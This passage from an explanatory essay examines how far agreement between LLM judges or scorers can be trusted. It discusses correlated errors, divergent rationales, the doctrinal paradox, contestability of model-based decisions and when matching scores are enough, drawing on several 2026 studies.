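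Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels or reasonable minority readings. When a label is wrong, two accurate judges will usually both look wrong. If each judge is right 96% of the time, their errors are independent, and 4% of labels are wrong, each will appear about 92% accurate and their apparent errors will correlate at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation for their weaker judges, but wrong labels affect it much more for judges that seldom err. The true correlation between frontier judges could therefore be well below 0.56.

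Agreement between models is still useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models from one family and 0.47 between models from different families. When the programs from a panel of models all behaved alike, they passed 95.2% of held-out tests, compared with 52.9% when the panel split. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) reports that when 34 models answered radiology questions, correct majorities typically included 88% of the models and wrong majorities 56%, though a few wrong answers also had strong support.

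Measuring which errors models share is more reliable than guessing from their names. In the fact-checking experiments of *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model from Google and the larger of two Qwen models from Alibaba had the most similar errors, more similar than the two Qwen models' errors were to each other.

### Whether different reasons are a warning sign

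Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tested something close to the sceptic's view. They had an eight-billion-parameter model answer medical exam questions eight times each. All eight answers agreed from the start on 746 questions, and were wrong on 100 of them. The researchers reasoned that the eight answers would cite the same mechanism if they were based on knowledge, but would each come with an improvised justification if they were based on a misconception.

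Another model scored how strongly the concluding claims of the eight rationales supported one another. In a random pair of unanimous answers, one right and one wrong, the right answer's rationales supported one another more strongly 59% of the time, or 61% on a second set of questions. Chance would give 50%, so diverging reasons are only weak evidence that a unanimous answer is wrong.

Adding documents with arguments against the answer worked better. The model then changed 14 to 27% of its wrong unanimous answers and 3 to 6% of its right ones.

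All eight answers came from one model, so the experiment can't show how to interpret different reasons from different models. The right interpretation probably depends on the task. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), which merges the reasoning of several models, finds that correct answers to expert-knowledge questions tend to state the same facts and rules, while correct answers on another test took different approaches. Different reasons should therefore worry a reader more when one particular fact decides the question than when several routes lead to the answer.

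Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, are more sceptical. They had six models answer 150 medical questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the Jaccard overlap between their concepts was only 8.8%. Bolla and colleagues conclude that two such models "do not necessarily corroborate each other". But when one model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists overlapped by only 3 to 14%, about 7% on average. Lists from two different models overlapped about as much as lists from the same model, so the lists are too unstable to show that the models had different reasons.

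### LLM judges and law students

Models can also agree because they share the wrong standard. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 assess 22 free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges compared its assessments with the court's reasoning and rated from 1 to 5 how comprehensively GPT-5.4 had handled each legal step.

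The LLM judges agreed with one another much more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09), but each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the LLM judges were reliable but not valid, because they shared a rating pattern that differed from the students'.

The contrast is smaller than it looks. The students were within a point of one another 87% of the time, and their alpha is low partly because most of their ratings were near the top of the scale. The low alpha also limits how well any judge could match the students' average. If a single student's ratings have a reliability of 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and a judge that perfectly tracked what the students had in common would correlate with that average at only about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is respectable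 by that standard, but Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is not. On conciseness, the LLM judges agreed no better than the students did (0.08 against 0.11).

The study shows that an alpha of 0.41 among LLM judges is not evidence that they judge legal reasoning as trained people do. But the LLM judges did well at the coarser task of ranking the three prompts, putting them in the same order as the students did.

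### When each model rejects the other's reason

The human-rights court is also a good setting for a harder case. A state may restrict expression only if the restriction has a basis in law, has a legitimate aim, and is necessary in a democratic society. Suppose three judges consider a ban on a leaflet, and nobody disputes that its aim is legitimate.

| | Basis in law? | Necessary? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
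| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Ban justified |
| Judge B | Yes | No | Violation |
| Judge C | No | Yes | Violation |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Violation |

Two of the three judges think the ban had a basis in law, and two think it was necessary. Combining these majority findings would mean upholding the ban, but the judges vote 2 to 1 that it violated free expression. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager analysed this problem, called the doctrinal paradox, in courts with several judges. It arises because judges B and C reach the same verdict for different reasons, and each thinks the other's reason is wrong.

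Whether to count verdicts or findings depends partly on what courts are for, but the choice also affects accuracy. Suppose each condition is as likely to hold as not, and each judge is right about each condition 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two judges say the ban had a basis in law and one says it didn't, so the chance that it did is 80%. The chance that it was necessary is also 80%, by the same reasoning. The chance that both conditions hold is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so the ban was probably justified even though most of the judges voted against it.

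The same assumptions show how much evidence B and C's agreement provides without A. Before any judge gives a score, the chance of a violation is 75%, because either failing is enough for a violation.

| What two judges report | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|
| Both find no basis in law, and neither considers necessity | 97% |
| One finds no basis in law, the other finds the ban unnecessary, and neither considers the other's point | 96% |
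| Each gives a different ground and rejects the other's | 75% |

In the last row, the two judges cancel each other out on both questions, so their agreement on the verdict adds nothing at all. Judges who give different grounds and haven't considered each other's are in a far stronger position, almost as strong as two who give the same ground. (For a claim that needs both conditions, such as that the ban was justified, separate confirmations are better. One judge on each condition raises the chance from 25% to 64%, while two on the same condition raise it to only 47%.)

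When a model doesn't cite a reason, the analyst can't tell from its citations whether it overlooked the reason or considered and rejected it. To find out, the analyst has to show each model the other's reason and ask whether it is valid.

The result changes if each model is more accurate on the ground it relies on. If C relies on the law and is right about it 90% of the time but about necessity only 60% of the time, and B is the reverse, the chance of a violation is 98% rather than 75%, even though each still rejects the other's ground. Mutual rejection should therefore lower trust most when there is no reason to think either model is more accurate on its own ground.

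### Agreement that leaves the reasons open

People often agree on a conclusion for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called these "incompletely theorized agreements" and defended them in the 1990s. For example, people may agree that the law should protect endangered species even though one cares about human benefit, another about the animals and a third about God's creation. If judges had to agree on their underlying reasons before ruling, they would decide very few cases. Sunstein argued that leaving those reasons unsettled lets people with deep disagreements live together, shows some respect to the losing side and leaves the law room to change.

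Much of this defence applies only to people who have to share a society, but the practical part also applies to two models scoring a report. If both models reject the same misleading claim, one because it harms investors and the other because it breaks a duty of honesty, an analyst can act on their agreement without deciding which moral theory is right.

Sunstein's argument also concerns disagreement about deep principles. Judges who set those principles aside still usually give narrower reasons for the result. B and C disagree about something more basic, whether the ban had a basis in law. Two models that disagree about whether a report contains a dated target are in the same position, and here one of them is wrong. Leaving their disagreement unresolved would keep a mistake that someone could find by checking the report.

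Agreement without shared reasons is also a poor guide to the next case. People who agree to protect endangered species may disagree about a species that is useless to humans. Sunstein accepted that some problems need more theory than his approach supplies. People can also agree on an unjust result.

### What a scored person can contest

Contestability is the ability of people affected by a decision to question, appeal or challenge it. They usually need to know the reasons for the decision, because someone who knows only that they scored 2 cannot tell what to dispute. In the United States, for example, a person refused credit is entitled to a statement of the specific reasons. If the reasons depend on which model an organisation uses, the grounds for appeal also depend on that choice.

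*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) shows how large that dependence can be. The study used 1,260 public comments on a proposed American rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. Four models, from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, classified each comment as supporting or opposing the rule and identified its main argument. On a hand-labelled sample of 150 comments, the models' accuracy on stance ranged from 91 to 96%.

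| | Models chose their own themes | Models used experts' 17 categories |
|---|---|---|
| All four agreed on stance and theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreed on stance | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The 1.4% figure probably exaggerates the disagreement. The researchers grouped similar labels by their embeddings but had no principled way to choose how similar two labels had to be. For instance, they describe one comment as having several framings, although the models' labels included "healthy food access" and "healthier food access". The 29.9% figure is more informative because the models chose from a fixed list. Their accuracy at choosing themes from that list ranged from 41 to 70%, so models that were almost equally good at identifying stance differed widely in how well they identified the argument.

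A convenience-store worker wrote that requiring stores to display a certain number of units would make perishable food spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled the comment "small store burden", Gemini labelled it "inventory waste", and the other two models labelled it small business impact. Each label is defensible, but an official who sees a small-business label might exempt small shops, while one who sees the waste label might relax the rule for fresh food in every shop. The worker could not object without seeing the label.

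Najera and colleagues recommend keeping each model's label, with the model's name attached, instead of merging them into one. That suits an agency trying to understand what the public has said, but is less helpful to an individual who needs to know what to appeal against. In the earlier public-housing example, if one model's letter mentions only the family's assets, the family may sell some and apply again, then be refused because of its home.

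An organisation can prevent this by settling its grounds when it makes the decision. It should list every ground that would justify the decision on its own, record which model and version produced the score, and not add new grounds on appeal unless the facts have changed. It can also correct the disputed fact and run the model again several times. If the score doesn't change, the stated reason was not the one that mattered, or was not the only one, and the organisation should give the person a fuller answer.

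### When a matching score is enough

Matching scores are often enough for sorting a large pile of documents. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 company reports, half of them with credible plans, and skips a closer reading whenever models A and B both say yes. If each model is 80% accurate and their errors are independent, the analyst skips 3,400 reports, 200 of which have no credible plan. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the analyst skips 4,200 reports, 600 of which have no credible plan. If the aim is to decide what to read first, and later checks will catch most mistakes, 600 may be acceptable whatever passages the models cited. Rankings and averages over many texts can also be reliable when the models' reasons differ, provided the errors don't all favour the same side.

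The analyst still needs texts with trusted answers to estimate how often the models are wrong together. These texts should resemble the ones to be scored, and there should be enough of them to include a fair number of errors. If each model is 92% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both models would be wrong on only about five of 100 texts.

Matching scores are not enough when the reason is part of the product, as with feedback on an essay or a summary of public comments. They are also not enough when a single score decides something important about a person, when the texts differ from those used to test the models, or when the people being scored can adapt to the models' habits. In these cases, someone should check whether the two models' citations differ more than each model's own citations do across repeated runs, and ask each model whether it accepts the other's main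 reason. If both models accept both reasons, they probably just chose different ones to cite. If each rejects the other's, a person should decide the disputed point from the text and disregard the matching scores.

A human reviewer should form a view before seeing the models' labels. In Najera and colleagues' study, a human annotator labelled 40 comments, then revised 21 of those labels after seeing the models' labels. Twelve of the revised labels matched one that a model had proposed. The annotator considered some of the changes improvements, but a reviewer who starts from the models' labels is no longer an independent check on them.

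Reviewers should also read a random sample of cases where both the scores and the reasons match. Two models that share a weakness can cite the same passage and misread it in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake.
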